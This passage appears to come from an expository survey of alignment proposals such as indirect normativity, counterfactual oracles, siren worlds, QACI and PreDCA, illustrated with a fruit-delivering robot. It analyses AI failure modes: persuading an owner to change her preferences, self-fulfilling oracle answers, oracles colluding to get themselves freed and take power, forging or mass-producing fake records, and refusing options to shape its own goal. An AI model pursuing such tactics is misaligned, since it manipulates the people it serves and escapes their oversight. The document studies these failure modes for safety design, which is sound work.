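The fruit robot can deliver 10 units of value if its owner wants apples and 4 if she wants pears. If the earlier evidence makes the two equally likely and answers to later questions don't count, its best option is to bring apples, with an expected value of 5. If it could ask honestly and use her answer, the expected value would be 7, so the constraint lowers the expected value by 2 units.

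A better record reduces the value lost to the constraint. If the record gives apples a probability of q, bringing apples has an expected value of 10q, while asking has an expected value of 10q + 4(1 − q). As long as apples remain the better guess, the constraint reduces the expected value by 4(1 − q).

| Probability of apples, given the record | Best result without asking | Result of asking honestly | Cost of the constraint |
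|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 9.4 | 0.4 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 9.94 | 0.04 |

The designers can therefore avoid most of the loss by asking her enough questions before the launch. But they have to think of the questions in time, and a record about apples and pears is little help when the shop first stocks mangoes.

A looser rule would fix the goal as whatever she wanted at the launch, and let later answers count as evidence about that. Honest asking is then worth 7 again and persuasion only 4. However, the agent has to know how its behaviour affected her answers. If it talks her into apples and mistakes her new preference for one she had at the launch, it still ends up with the wrong goal.

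### Indirect normativity

No record of a person's choices will cover every decision that a very capable agent might face. The designers need some way to get a complete goal out of a limited record. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, proposed letting the recorded person work it out. (Paul Christiano later co-wrote the report about the SmartVault. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure for finding out what is good instead of a description of it.)

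The definition has four parts:

1. Before the launch, somebody records what a person perceives and how she responds.
2. The simplest model that gives the same responses to the same inputs stands in for the person.
3. The definition imagines this model in a favourable environment, with a powerful computer to help her think.
4. What she outputs at the end determines the AI's utility.

If M_D is the simplest model that fits the record D, and E is the imagined environment, we can write this as

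U = M_D(E)

The AI can't influence the person in this imagined room. It doesn't need to simulate her deliberation, because it can reason about what she would probably conclude. Even an AI no smarter than we are could work out that she wouldn't want it to burn down an orchard to get one apple. It could also question the living person, since her answers are evidence of what the imagined person would say. An answer the AI had talked her into would be poor evidence, because the imagined person wasn't subject to that persuasion. The closed record therefore fixes the goal but still lets the AI learn more about it, much as the looser rule does for the fruit robot.

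The output could be a function that scores possible worlds, but Christiano had in mind something simpler, a single number that the AI tries to maximize. For this to work, the person in the imagined environment has to take the AI's behaviour into account, perhaps by using her computer to predict it before she outputs a score. Readers of the proposal worried that this lets the AI influence her after all, since its choices now affect her output. One reply was that she should start without any input from the AI and model it only once she knows how to do so safely. That makes the safety of the scheme depend on her judgement. Another worry was that an AI unable to guess her output might use vast resources trying to calculate it.

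The model may still fail to represent the person. A small error can make a computer program useless, and the same might be true of a model of a brain. Christiano answers that a broken model would make bad predictions, so the recorded behaviour would rule it out. If a rival model gives the person's actual response half the probability that an accurate model does at each of 40 moments, its likelihood is lower by a factor of 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion.

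This answer works for situations like those in the record, but no record shows someone thinking for centuries. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a 2023 blog essay, discusses a version from Bostrom's book in which the modelled brain reflects for that long, and objects that all models are wrong. An error too small to notice in a month of recorded behaviour could matter a great deal after centuries of reflection, and there would be no real person to compare the result with.

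The simplest model might also not be a model of her. In *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), Christiano had already noted that if the universe follows short deterministic laws, the best description of a person's behaviour may be a description of the whole universe. It would reproduce her responses without separating her from everything else, so the designers couldn't simply move her into the imagined room. (A description of some computer that simulates her would raise the same problem.)

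The designers also have to choose the conditions in the room, because her conclusions may depend on which books she reads first and whom she can talk to. Researchers disagree about how much help a person would need to work out her real values. Christiano's *Indirect decision theory* similarly defines the utility of a world as how good he would judge it to be after idealized reflection, which leaves the ideal conditions open. He claimed that, as far as he knew, the 2012 proposal was the first precisely specified goal that "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences" when an AI pursues it without restrictions, but he didn't think it was an adequate solution.

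### What she would have said anyway

The designers could also count later reports but correct them for the agent's influence. The goal would be the report the person would have given if the agent had left her alone. The comparison agent in the grid experiment by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues had this kind of goal.

Suppose the fruit robot's owner can fill in a printed form that asks which fruit she wants. If the robot hands her the form and says nothing else, her answer is almost exactly what she would have written without the robot, so the robot expects 7. If it first spends an hour complaining about pears, it can no longer infer from her answer what she would have written, so it has to guess and expects only 4. The robot does better by keeping quiet, even though her answer comes after the launch.

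But the agent has to estimate what would have happened if it had not acted, which nobody can observe. This is easy for one form on one afternoon. After the robot has done her shopping for ten years, nobody can say much about what she would have wanted without it. She might have taken up gardening, or bought a different robot that persuaded her to prefer pears. The more the two worlds differ, the less her counterfactual wishes have to do with the woman the robot is actually shopping for.

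### An oracle that gets no credit when people read its answer

Stuart Armstrong found a way to make a counterfactual world sometimes occur. His proposal concerns an oracle, an AI that people try to make safe by only letting it answer questions. An oracle can still affect the world through its answers, and rewarding it for accuracy may lead it to give self-fulfilling answers.

Suppose a greengrocer uses an oracle to forecast how many pears she will sell on Saturday. The oracle loses points equal to the square of its error, so it loses 9 points for being off by 3. She normally sells an average of 40 pears, with a standard deviation of 10, but she now orders exactly as many as the oracle forecasts. If it forecasts 0, she orders none and sells none, so the forecast is perfect. If it forecasts 40, it loses points whenever customers want fewer than 40. An oracle scored on every forecast would therefore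 forecast 0.

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, describe a counterfactual oracle that doesn't have this incentive. An automatic device occasionally erases the answer before anyone sees it, perhaps one time in a hundred. The greengrocer then places her usual order, and the device compares the hidden forecast with her sales. Only these occasions affect the oracle's score. If E is the event that the device erases the answer, S the score, a the answer and Y the actual outcome, the oracle maximizes

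P(E) · 𝔼[S(a, Y) | E]

The probability of an erasure doesn't depend on the answer, so the oracle should give its best forecast for a Saturday when nobody reads it. A forecast of 40 then loses an average of 10² = 100 points, while a forecast of 0 loses an average of 40² + 10² = 1,700. The oracle gives the same forecast on the other 99 occasions because it can't determine beforehand whether the device will erase its answer.

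This works for questions that somebody can settle without seeing the answer, such as next week's prices or what a person will write on a form. It can also help with harder work, as when the greengrocer asks what a team of experts would recommend after studying her business for a month. If the device erases the answer, the team does the study and an automatic system compares their report with the prediction. Otherwise she reads the prediction and saves a month of work. Over a hundred such questions, she would pay for about one real study.

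Armstrong later held a competition to find good questions. The announcement, *Contest*, requires each run of the oracle to be a single episode. The oracle gets its reward by the end of the episode and answers no other question before then, so it has no reason to manipulate people over a longer period. This rules out a long conversation to clarify a question. *Contest* also warns that an answer may describe "another world, that we don't inhabit". If the oracle predicts a fire in the shop, the greengrocer can prevent it by fixing the wiring. But she can't ask what will happen if she follows its advice, since nobody reads the advice on the occasions that determine the oracle's score.

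The oracle also can't recover the fruit robot's lost 2 units unless someone asks the owner. If its only record leaves apples and pears equally likely, its prediction of what she will write on her form is right only half the time.

*Oracle paper*, a post announcing this work, mentions a second design that limits how much information the oracle can transmit. For example, the oracle might have to choose from a list of eight answers, so its choice carries only three bits. This leaves little room for persuasion, so the oracle can be scored on answers that people read, but someone has to write the list first.

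The counterfactual oracle's safety depends on whether it really ignores the effects of its answers being read. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, this varies with the exact counterfactual, how the trained model represents it, and whether there are other oracles. The essay adds that some counterfactuals would be safer than the ones people have an idea how to implement. A comment on *Oracle paper* describes how one of several oracles might persuade people to free it, then take power and free the rest. Each oracle could then have a reason to give answers that make it more likely that all of them are released, even if erasing its own answer prevents that answer from having any effect.

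The world where the device erased the answer could also contain a dangerous AI. If someone asks what a website will say next year, and the AI writes that page in the erased world, an accurate oracle will show us the AI's text. The AI would include a message for us only if it cared about influencing a world other than its own. The risk is smaller for a question about pear sales, because the AI can do very little to manipulate us through a number.

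### Erased and forged traces

A time-ordering constraint counts only evidence from before the agent acted, but the agent can know the past only through traces that still exist, such as an old photograph, a receipt, or the way someone arranged her kitchen before the launch. Other people could destroy these traces or add false ones. Critics raised this problem for PreDCA, a proposal by the AI theorist Vanessa Kosoy in which the agent infers a person's goal from what that person did before the agent existed.

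An agent that cares about what actually happened before its launch has little to gain from forging evidence. Writing "apples" on an old receipt doesn't change what the owner wanted, and the agent would remember doing it. But if a designer mistakenly defines the goal as whatever a particular file contains, the agent can change its goal by editing the file, even if the file is labeled "before launch".

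Forgery by somebody else can still mislead the agent. Suppose apples and pears start out equally likely, and a real receipt matches the owner's wish 90% of the time. A receipt for apples then raises the probability of apples to 90%. If the agent thinks there is a one in five chance that an apple farmer planted it, the probability is

(0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2) / (0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 77%

The agent could raise this again by checking her bank statement or asking a neighbour, provided the farmer hasn't got to them as well.

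PreDCA's defenders think a capable agent would find enough of these other traces, because events leave marks in many places and tampering with one mark leaves new ones. They add that an agent too weak to reconstruct the past would probably also be too weak to do much damage. Critics reply that nobody has shown how much of the past is recoverable, and that a large enough explosion might leave too little evidence to reconstruct what came before it.

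The argument from weakness isn't very reassuring, because an agent could be excellent at buying fruit or at engineering and still have almost no information about one woman's private wishes three years earlier. Keeping several protected copies of the record helps, but only with facts that somebody recorded.

### One record, many sets of values

Even a complete and genuine record of what someone did doesn't show why she did it. If the woman buys apples every week and throws half of them away, she might like having more fruit in the house than she eats, or she might be bad at planning. An agent that wants to serve her wishes has to separate her values from her mistakes.

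Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that her behaviour can't settle this. They represent a person by a reward function R, which says what she values, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her biases. A pair fits her observed policy π whenever

p(R) = π

For every policy π and every reward function, some planner makes this equation true, such as one that outputs π whatever the reward function is. The fruit buyer's record is therefore compatible with very different accounts of her.

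| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Fresh fruit, mostly apples | Fairly sensibly, but she overestimates how much she will eat |
| Nothing | She does what the record shows, regardless of her values |
| Doing exactly what the record shows | She takes whatever has the highest immediate reward |
| Avoiding exactly what the record shows | She takes whatever has the lowest immediate reward |

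A simplicity prior doesn't rule out the last three accounts, though most people would reject them at once. Any account must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and these three contain hardly anything else. The sensible account must also specify which of her actions were mistakes. If this takes 20 extra bits, the prior favours the account in which she values nothing by 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. Another year of receipts wouldn't change the ratio, since both accounts predict every purchase. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that the agent already knows her policy perfectly.

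Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about simplicity is only partly formal, because the length of a description depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is the shortest, but the two argue that it won't be the shortest in any reasonable language. They also point out that a sensible account has a counterpart of about the same complexity, with the opposite values and a planner that acts as if those values were reversed.

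To choose between such accounts, the agent needs normative assumptions, which no observation can supply. PreDCA gives complicated goals a lower weight, so it would infer that someone who picks an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato probably wants red things, not that exact list. But it also measures how well a person's actions serve a proposed goal, compared with other things she could have done. This counts against the idea that she consistently acts against her own goals, because it in effect makes the normative assumption that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want.

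*Normative assumptions* considers using regret as evidence of mistakes. If people's regrets usually point to real mistakes, the woman's annoyance at her rotten apples is evidence that she bought too many. The essay suggests asking people which of their regrets are genuine, and warns that an agent relying on regret alone might simply try to minimize it. If only evidence from before the launch counts, someone has to ask these questions before then.

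Christiano's proposal avoids part of the problem. It needs only a model of how she would respond in the imagined room, so it never has to separate her values from her biases. But she would still have those biases in the room, and they may affect her final output unless she notices and corrects them.

### Options that appeal to a fixed judge

Suppose the record is genuine and the agent has an accurate model of the person's judgement. It can't change that judgement, but it can look for whatever the judgement rates most highly. Armstrong described this danger in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), partly in response to Christiano's proposal.

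Armstrong imagines an evil AI that has to design future worlds and show them honestly to a human inspector. If the inspector approves of a world, it becomes real. The AI can do harm only through its choice of worlds, but a whole future contains far more than anyone can check. The AI could design one that seems to deepen the inspector's understanding of her own values while hiding immense suffering in places she will never look. He calls this a siren world.

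The AI is there only to show that such worlds are possible. A search through every possible future would find them even if nobody had designed them. It would also find what he calls marketing worlds, which contain no deliberate evil but are arranged to impress the inspector. In one of his examples, one superintelligence looks after independent, happy people, while another controls puppets that can appear to feel anything. When an outside observer scores both worlds for happiness, the puppets can always appear happier. Better inspection methods wouldn't remove the problem, because the search would then favour worlds that pass those inspections too.

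As a remedy, Armstrong suggests searching less thoroughly. The agent could choose at random among worlds that seem good enough, or take the first acceptable one, as a commenter proposed. It could also consider only a limited set of realistic choices. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to 2²⁵ futures, or about 33.6 million. If one possible world in a trillion were a marketing world, and these futures were no more likely than others to be one, the chance that they included any would be about 1 in 30,000. A search through ten trillion worlds would almost certainly find one.

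These figures depend on an invented frequency. Armstrong also requires that none of the available choices involve an AI that optimizes for the inspector's approval, because such an AI could turn an ordinary-looking choice into a marketing world.

One commenter asked how anyone could search through whole universes, since no computer could simulate them. Armstrong answered that Christiano's original proposal has this problem, and that people might also ask an AI to simulate the results of a plan and then approve or reject what they see. The SmartVault works much like this, but with a predicted video instead of a simulated world. The person in Christiano's imagined room could write a rule for scoring candidate worlds instead of looking at them. But the AI would then search for worlds that satisfy the rule, including ones she didn't foresee.

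### People who change their minds

A closed record can also go out of date. Suppose it shows for certain that the owner wants apples at the launch, and that each year there is a 10% chance that she switches to the other fruit. After t years, the probability that she wants apples is

½ · (1 + 0.8ᵗ)

A robot that always follows the record then falls further behind one that asks honestly each time.

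| Years since the launch | Probability that she wants apples | Expected value if the robot follows the record | Expected value if it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 90% | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 66% | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 55% | 5.5 | 7.3 |

These values depend on what she wants at the time. Every apple the robot delivers is a complete success by its own standard, so it has no indication that anything is wrong. Carroll and colleagues describe the same failure in an AI that keeps pushing a man named Derek to write poetry after he has stopped wanting to.

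The goal in the record could allow for this. If asked before the launch, the owner would probably have said that she wanted whichever fruit she felt like eating on the day, and a person reflecting in Christiano's imagined room might reach the same conclusion. Christiano prefers indirect goals such as "do whatever it is that people want", with the AI asking them when the time comes. But if her later wishes count as they are, the robot can again gain by persuading her to want apples. If they count only as they would have been without the robot, it has to guess what she would have wanted.

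Designers could also close a new record every year. The robot can't alter this year's goal, but it can influence the woman who will help define the next one. If it judges plans by its current goal, as Dewey's agent does, it sees no value in bringing her pears next year. It therefore has a reason to keep her fond of apples until the new record closes.

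## Counting only evidence with the right causal history

A record that closed before the launch is useful only if the agent can find it. Within each of its hypotheses about the world, the agent must locate the record or the woman who answered the questions. A capable agent could fill the future with copies that contain more convenient answers and are easier to find than the original.

A causal-history constraint counts evidence only if it came about in a specified way, which could exclude those copies. Two theoretical proposals try to define such a constraint precisely enough for a very capable AI. Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) relies on locating a piece of data that is older than the AI. Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, short for "precursor detection, classification and assistance", relies on identifying a person who could have prevented the AI from existing.

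### Locating a question, an answer and the AI

In QACI, a computer generates a long random string, called the question, and gives it to a person the designers trust. Some time later, she saves a file of a fixed size, called the answer. The designers then launch the AI.

The random string serves only to mark the event so that the AI can find it later. A string of 300 random bits has about 2 · 10⁹⁰ possible values, so a second copy will almost certainly never arise by chance.

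The AI's goal comes from a counterfactual answer, the one the woman would have given if the question had been a different string, such as a request for a way to score the AI's possible actions. She would have found a readable message instead of noise, thought about it and written a reply. Her reply can ask for the procedure to run again with her notes as the new question, so that her earlier self receives them at the start. She can repeat this as often as she likes without giving a rival company time to launch a dangerous AI, because each run covers the same short stretch of time.

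QACI resembles Christiano's indirect normativity, but it leaves the person in her original surroundings, so nobody has to separate her from the rest of the universe. The AI takes a hypothesis that describes the whole universe, replaces one string in it and works out what happens next. If the string came from a quantum process, and every possible outcome of that process occurs in some branch of reality, the AI may be able to look for the branch where the process produced the replacement string instead of swapping it in.

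The AI still has to find the string. A location in Leake's sense includes a place and a time, and also how the physical state of a memory chip encodes the data. The AI would have many weighted guesses. It might give 40% to one location and 25% to another, each with its own method for inserting a replacement. It then keeps only the combinations in which

question < answer < first instance of the AI

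where x < y means that x causally precedes y.

The word "first" is essential because, after the launch, the AI could stage the whole procedure again with a new question, a new answer and a fresh copy of itself. The staged events would be in the right order, but they would all come after the AI's first instance, so they would not count. For "first" to have a clear meaning, each hypothesis should describe a single world, so Leake leaned towards single-world hypotheses over one enormous program that runs every possible world.

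### Innocent and adversarial mislocation

The AI can pick the wrong data by mistake. Suppose it locates the question in a backup file that nobody opens. If it replaces the string there, the woman still sees the original noise, so her answer is the same whatever the AI asks. A badly chosen encoding could also turn the new question into gibberish. Such errors make the answers useless, but nobody designed them to push the AI's goal in a particular direction.

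In an adversarial mislocation, an agent arranges the world so that the AI's guesses pick out data the agent controls. The agent could be the AI itself, trying to make its job easier, or a distant alien civilization. Leake wants the definition to work even if the AI fills almost all of the future it can reach with fake question-and-answer pairs that are as easy as possible to locate.

Suppose, for example, that describing the original question's location takes 500 bits, and the AI engraves a fake on a huge tower that takes only 490 bits to describe. Under a simplicity prior, the fake gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the original. A causal check removes fakes, but Leake's sketch allows for a check that only lowers confidence in a suspicious location.

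| Share of its weight that the fake keeps after the causal check | Resulting probability of the original |
|---|---|
| 100% (no check) | 0.1% |
| 1% | 8.9% |
| 0.01% | 90.7% |
| 0.0001% | 99.9% |

A check that removes 99% of the fake's weight still leaves the AI serving the fake most of the time. The designers can't choose a safe tolerance in advance either, because the AI could build a thousand towers. If the check gives later copies any weight, the AI can overcome it by making more of them.

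The harm from the remaining weight depends on how the AI combines its guesses. In QACI, it averages the goals from all the locations. If 5% of the weight is on locations that an adversary controls, the adversary has some influence on every decision. One critic suggested following a single hypothesis drawn at random, which would give a 95% chance of no adversarial influence and a 5% chance of complete adversarial control. He wasn't sure that this would be safer.

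### The formal version

Leake and Persson, working at the research organization Orthogonal, later wrote QACI out as mathematics. They define a location through two programs. One splits a state of the world, w, into the string q and everything else, τ, and the other puts a state together again:

decode(w) = (q, τ)

encode(q′, τ) = w′

Here q′ is the replacement question and w′ is the counterfactual world that contains it. A location gets more weight if the two programs are short and fast, and if the counterfactual world shares more of its past with the real one. The definition also gives more weight to the states closest in time where the programs work, to stop attackers from capturing the location with their own strings.

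Leake and Persson use two very large files, which they call observations, to place the question before the launch. The files could include the AI's code, an explanation of the plan and a copy of Wikipedia, and they help the AI work out which world it is in. The designers make the first file before the question exists and the second after it, but still before the launch. The definition requires the question to come before the second file, so a fake question made after the launch fails, provided the AI locates the second file correctly. The AI could try to forge that file too, so the protection depends on whether the contents of the two files are enough to identify where they belong in history.

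A signature protects the answer, in place of an explicit requirement that the answer come before the AI. The AI looks for a signed string that comes soon after the counterfactual question. People compute the signature with a function that must require more computation than the AI can do, whatever method it uses. Leake and Persson suggest a function that needs a quantum computer, with the AI restricted to ordinary computers. The function should also take longer to compute than the decoding program can run, since otherwise that program could produce a signed answer that nobody had written.

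A signature shows only that somebody ran the function. If the woman fell ill before she finished, the nearest signed string might come from someone else with access to the signing machine. In the counterfactual world, that could be another AI or a person operating the machine on its behalf. The original rule also sets a deadline for the answer, which would exclude at least some of these strings.

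### Who could have prevented the AI

Kosoy's proposal doesn't need a file, because the AI identifies the people whose goals count by their place in its own causal history.

Counting only evidence with the right causal history requires a view of the world in which the AI is not at the centre. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel), hypotheses cover both the physical world and the results of computations. An operation called the bridge transform roughly determines which computations the physical universe carries out. Suppose a robot turns left if a certain program outputs 0 and right if it outputs 1. The state of the world then depends on the program's output, which indicates that the universe is running the program. People count as programs too, if the theory is right to treat what happens in a brain as computation.

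Let G be the AI and H some other agent. Under a given hypothesis, H is a precursor of G if there is a policy σ such that, in the counterfactual where H follows σ, G's code doesn't run. The fruit robot has many precursors by this definition.

| Agent | How it could have kept the robot's code from ever running | Precursor? |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer who started the robot | By not pressing the button | Yes |
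| The engineer's cat | By gnawing through the power cable | Yes |
| Aliens who could have invaded Earth long ago | By invading | Yes |
| A child born a year after the launch | In no way, though she may later switch the robot off | No |
| A copy of the owner that the robot builds | In no way, since it exists only because of what the robot did | No |

The last row shows how the test deals with later copies. The AI works out which programs are running without first assuming a policy for itself. The copy runs only under some of the robot's policies, so the hypothesis doesn't establish that it runs, and the AI never applies the test to it. Kosoy treats altered people the same way. If the AI modifies the humans, only the humans from before the modification are precursors, so the AI can't improve its score by changing what they want.

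That is clearest for drastic changes, such as brain surgery that turns the owner into a different program. Persuasion is a harder case, because if the owner is a program, a conversation with the robot is just another input, and she is still the same program afterward. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) addresses this with a successor to PreDCA, in which the AI finds the point on the user's timeline at which it begins to influence her and learns only from her past up to that point. Because it identifies her as a program, it can also consider how she would have acted in situations that never arose. For example, even if she never saw a mango before the launch, the program may still determine how she would respond to one.

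### When the creation of the AI is certain

The precursor test has a technical gap in the cases that seem most obvious, such as a hypothesis under which the engineer is certain to press the button. To test whether she is a precursor, the AI has to consider a counterfactual in which she doesn't press it, but the hypothesis rules that out.

The causal graphs of Hammond and colleagues avoid this by replacing the mechanism behind a variable. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave some facts completely open, without even giving them probabilities, and the usual infra-Bayesian counterfactual narrows down those open facts. If the engineer's choice isn't open, the counterfactual produces an inconsistent hypothesis, much as P(no robot | she refuses) is 0/0 in ordinary probability when she never refuses. So the test can miss the person who most obviously created the AI.

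An infra-Bayesian agent judges each policy by the worst case that a hypothesis allows. If the hypothesis leaves the engineer's choice completely open, she might refuse no matter what the AI is like. The allowed cases then always include a world without the AI, so no policy can score higher than that world. Kosoy notes that this is likely to make the hypothesis useless to the AI, as if the evidence had refuted it.

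She suggests three ways out. A hypothesis that fixes the engineer's choice may take so many extra bits to describe that its weight is negligible. The engineer's choice may also depend on the AI's policy, because the engineer starts the AI only if she expects it to behave well. The engineer might then refuse to start the AI, but the AI can avoid this by having the right policy, so the hypothesis remains useful and the test detects the engineer.

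The third suggestion changes the test so that the AI also examines coarser versions of the original hypothesis, which allow everything the original allows and more. One might be simply that the engineer either presses the button or doesn't. The AI can use a coarser version for the counterfactual if it isn't much more complex than the original. In a later refinement, the AI takes all the coarser versions in its simplicity prior together, applies the counterfactual to them, and rescales the result. Kosoy calls these soft counterfactuals. She still lists possible holes in the definition of a precursor among her main concerns about the proposal, and thinks only further mathematical work can give enough confidence in it.

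### Choosing the user among the precursors

PreDCA needs a classifier to separate humans from other precursors, so that the robot doesn't average its owner's wishes with those of a cat or aliens. Kosoy says she has no concrete plan for building this classifier, though it might use a rough model of the human brain. She also wants the AI to identify one particular user by how closely the two are in contact.

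We can measure the AI's influence on another agent by how much that agent's observations would reveal about the AI's action if the AI chose it at random. This quantity is called mutual information. If the robot prints one of 1,024 equally likely messages and the owner reads it, she learns 10 bits. A neighbour who overhears only which half of the list the message came from learns 1 bit, and a stranger in another city learns nothing.

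Running the same test over time gives two regions. The first, a future causal cone, contains everything the AI has been able to influence since it started. The second, a past causal cone, contains everything that could have influenced the AI by some later time t. Only agents in two-way contact with the AI fall where the cones overlap.

The fruit robot's owner might read a message and reply within ten seconds, so she is in the overlap when t is ten seconds. An engineer who receives a nightly report and sends back an update enters it after a day. Aliens four light years away can't enter it for at least eight years, since a signal has to reach them and return. As a first approximation, the user is the precursor who enters the overlap earliest.

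The user can see every symbol the robot prints, but the robot's camera can't record every nerve signal in her brain, so the designers don't know how much mutual information to require. Kosoy suggests making t short enough that the designers expect only the user to be in the overlap, then choosing the agent who remains in it when the AI requires the most mutual information.

The AI still needs the precursor test because closeness alone doesn't establish which agent came first. Without the test, the AI could build a new agent in the same room, give it perfect access to its sensors, and make that agent the user.

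The version in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* similarly starts the AI up in a room with one person, who reads its output while a camera records her. During its early history, the AI has a short, tight causal loop with her and nobody else. It discards any hypothesis in which it finds no user or more than one. Kosoy warns that the designers must correctly set the threshold for what counts as an agent and make sure that nobody else is in the room. Otherwise, she says, they risk the AI version of *The Fly*, a film in which a machine merges a scientist with an insect that got in with him.

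Another difficulty is deciding where the person ends. Her inputs and outputs could be light on her retina and movements of her muscles, or signals at the edge of her brain, and they may or may not include her inner speech. An AI that learned about her muscles through sensors might also end up with a pointer to the sensors, which is the same as Yudkowsky's problem with the button. Kosoy hopes to settle this with a general theory of which computations form an agent, but that theory doesn't exist yet.

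### A forged copy made after the launch

Suppose that after the launch, the robot writes a new file in which the owner says she wants apples. QACI's original rule excludes the file if the AI correctly locates its own first instance, while the formal version relies on the second observation and the signature to exclude it. PreDCA treats the file only as evidence about the past, so the robot gains nothing by forging it.

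Forgeries by other people are less simple. An apple farmer who was alive before the launch also counts as a precursor, since he could have sabotaged the factory. The test for close contact should exclude him, but a farmer who intercepts all of the robot's messages and writes the replies may be in closer contact with it than the owner. A causal test would then work as specified but pick out the wrong person. Designers would have to prevent this by controlling the room.

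### A person whom an earlier AI influenced

Suppose the owner spent the five years before the launch using a shopping app that persuaded her to hate pears. Her answer still comes after the question and before the robot. She is still the closest precursor, and the robot had no influence on her. Both proposals therefore accept the wishes the app gave her. PreDCA's classifier should treat the app as irrelevant, so the robot won't serve the app's goal directly, but this doesn't undo the app's effect on the owner.

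A stricter rule could count only her wishes from before any AI influenced her. But if she had read an algorithmically ranked news feed since she was fifteen, the robot would be acting on wishes she had at fourteen or younger. The designers could try to subtract the app's influence instead, but they would have to estimate what she would have wanted without it.

The earlier AI could also be last year's version of the same robot. PreDCA checks whether G's source code would have run, and changing one line makes it different source code, so the owner's conversations with the old version count as part of her untouched past. The designers could treat all versions as one AI and go back to the first, but they would need a rule for how similar two programs must be.

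### People who act on a prediction of the AI

An agent can also influence events before its launch if somebody predicts what it will do. Suppose the owner can test the robot's program in a simulator before she fills in the form that sets its goal. The robot can again deliver 10 units in apples or 4 in pears, and she is equally likely to want either. A robot that follows the form delivers 7 units on average.

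Now consider a robot whose policy is to refuse to bring pears. If the owner wants apples, it gets 10. If she wants pears and has seen the simulation, she decides that there is no point in asking for them and writes "apples", so the robot again gets 10. If she wants pears but hasn't seen the simulation, she writes "pears" and the robot gets 0. With a probability a that she has seen it, the robot expects

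½ · 10 + ½ · 10a = 5 + 5a

which is more than 7 when a is above 40%. The form is entirely genuine and predates the launch, but the robot's policy has still changed what it says.

Whether the robot would choose this policy depends on how it makes decisions. If it treats the form as already written, it gains nothing by refusing pears, but it may refuse them if it considers that its policy affects the simulation. Philosophers study such cases through Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has filled a box according to what it expects someone to choose. Kosoy's infra-Bayesian agents take such predictions into account, so she can't dismiss the case.

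A fixed date gives no protection here. The order rule in QACI might, if the simulator ran the AI's actual code. The first instance of the AI would then arguably be the one in the simulator, so the form would come too late to count. But an engineer may be able to predict the AI just as well by reading its code without running it. If the engineer described the code to the owner before she filled in the form, the rule would still accept the form.

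PreDCA handles this better because it infers what the owner wants rather than relying on what she wrote. Her program includes a tendency to write "apples" when the robot refuses pears. An AI that infers her goal correctly would conclude that she wanted pears all along, so it would gain nothing by refusing them. This works only if the inference is right and the prediction hasn't changed her wishes. If she learned from the simulator that she could never have pears and lost her taste for them, the robot's policy would have changed the goal itself.

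The later version seems able to exclude even this. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes causality as a relation between computations, in which the results of one control whether another runs or what input it gets. By that standard, the robot begins to influence the owner when she opens the simulator, so only her past before then should count. A vague expectation about robots that she got from a film wouldn't make the cutoff earlier, because it would be the same whatever this robot's program did. But if the robot's developers had studied accurate predictions of its behaviour for years, there might be little of their past left to learn from.

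### Which computations are running

A critic of PreDCA argued that its method for finding running programs can also count programs that aren't running. In his example, one program searches for a proof that a formal system is consistent and another for a proof that it isn't. If one succeeds, the other can't. For a simpler case with the same structure, suppose a shop's computer checks whether a number is prime and lights a lamp if it is. No computer anywhere runs a program that checks whether the number is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself. But if we suppose that such a program would output "composite", the prime checker has to output "not prime" and the lamp stays dark. The state of the world therefore depends on the composite checker's output too, so the test counts that program as running.

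The critic concludes that the method actually finds programs whose outputs the universe has information about. He thinks this follows so naturally from the theory that removing it would require a substantial change. It could make it hard, when choosing the user, to distinguish a person from a detailed forecast of that person.

He also objected that the theory let the AI place only positive value on computations, so it would always prefer more of them to run. Such an AI couldn't properly represent the wishes of someone who wants less suffering. In later edits, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reports a "seemingly satisfactory solution" to this problem. It also reports that a conjecture about recovering an agent's utility function from its behaviour is false as stated, though other versions might be true. The successor to PreDCA, which Kosoy now calls computational superimitation, is still an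 informal outline.

Even if the AI finds the right woman, what it infers from her past may be too crude. PreDCA weighs each candidate utility function U roughly by

2^(−K(U)) / P(a random policy serves U at least as well as hers does)

where K(U) is the number of bits needed to describe U. A reader objected that people's values after careful reflection are probably more complicated than the ones they act on now. Suppose that one candidate is "certain chemical states of happiness in brains" and another is the kind of happiness she would endorse after reflection, and that her behaviour serves both equally well. If the second takes 30 more bits to describe, the first gets about a billion times its weight, and it would favour keeping everyone's brain in a vat. In QACI the person can at least reflect before she answers. The critic raised a similar concern about habits that are peculiar to one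 civilization, which an AI could mistake for people's basic values.

Such mistakes would be hard to correct. Kosoy acknowledges that once the AI is confident it has identified the right people, it will defer to them only as far as its inferred goal requires.

Leake has since planned a simpler QACI that wouldn't need the random string, because it identifies the user as whoever is interacting with the computer that runs the AI. This is close to Kosoy's choice of user, but it would make QACI more dependent on the AI having the right hypothesis about what is using that computer.

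The critic's main worry about PreDCA is that the AI's hypothesis determines whom it serves. Instead of searching safely through possible AIs, designers now have to search safely through possible worlds, and that search may be just as large. Kosoy replies that the AI will use a learning algorithm that mathematicians have proved, or at least have reason to believe, converges on the correct hypothesis. Nobody has such an algorithm for an environment as complex as the real world. Kosoy also proposes a filter against hypotheses in which someone is simulating the AI, and conjectures that an AI and a user in close contact will form similar beliefs about the world they share.

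## Hypotheses in which the past itself is simulated

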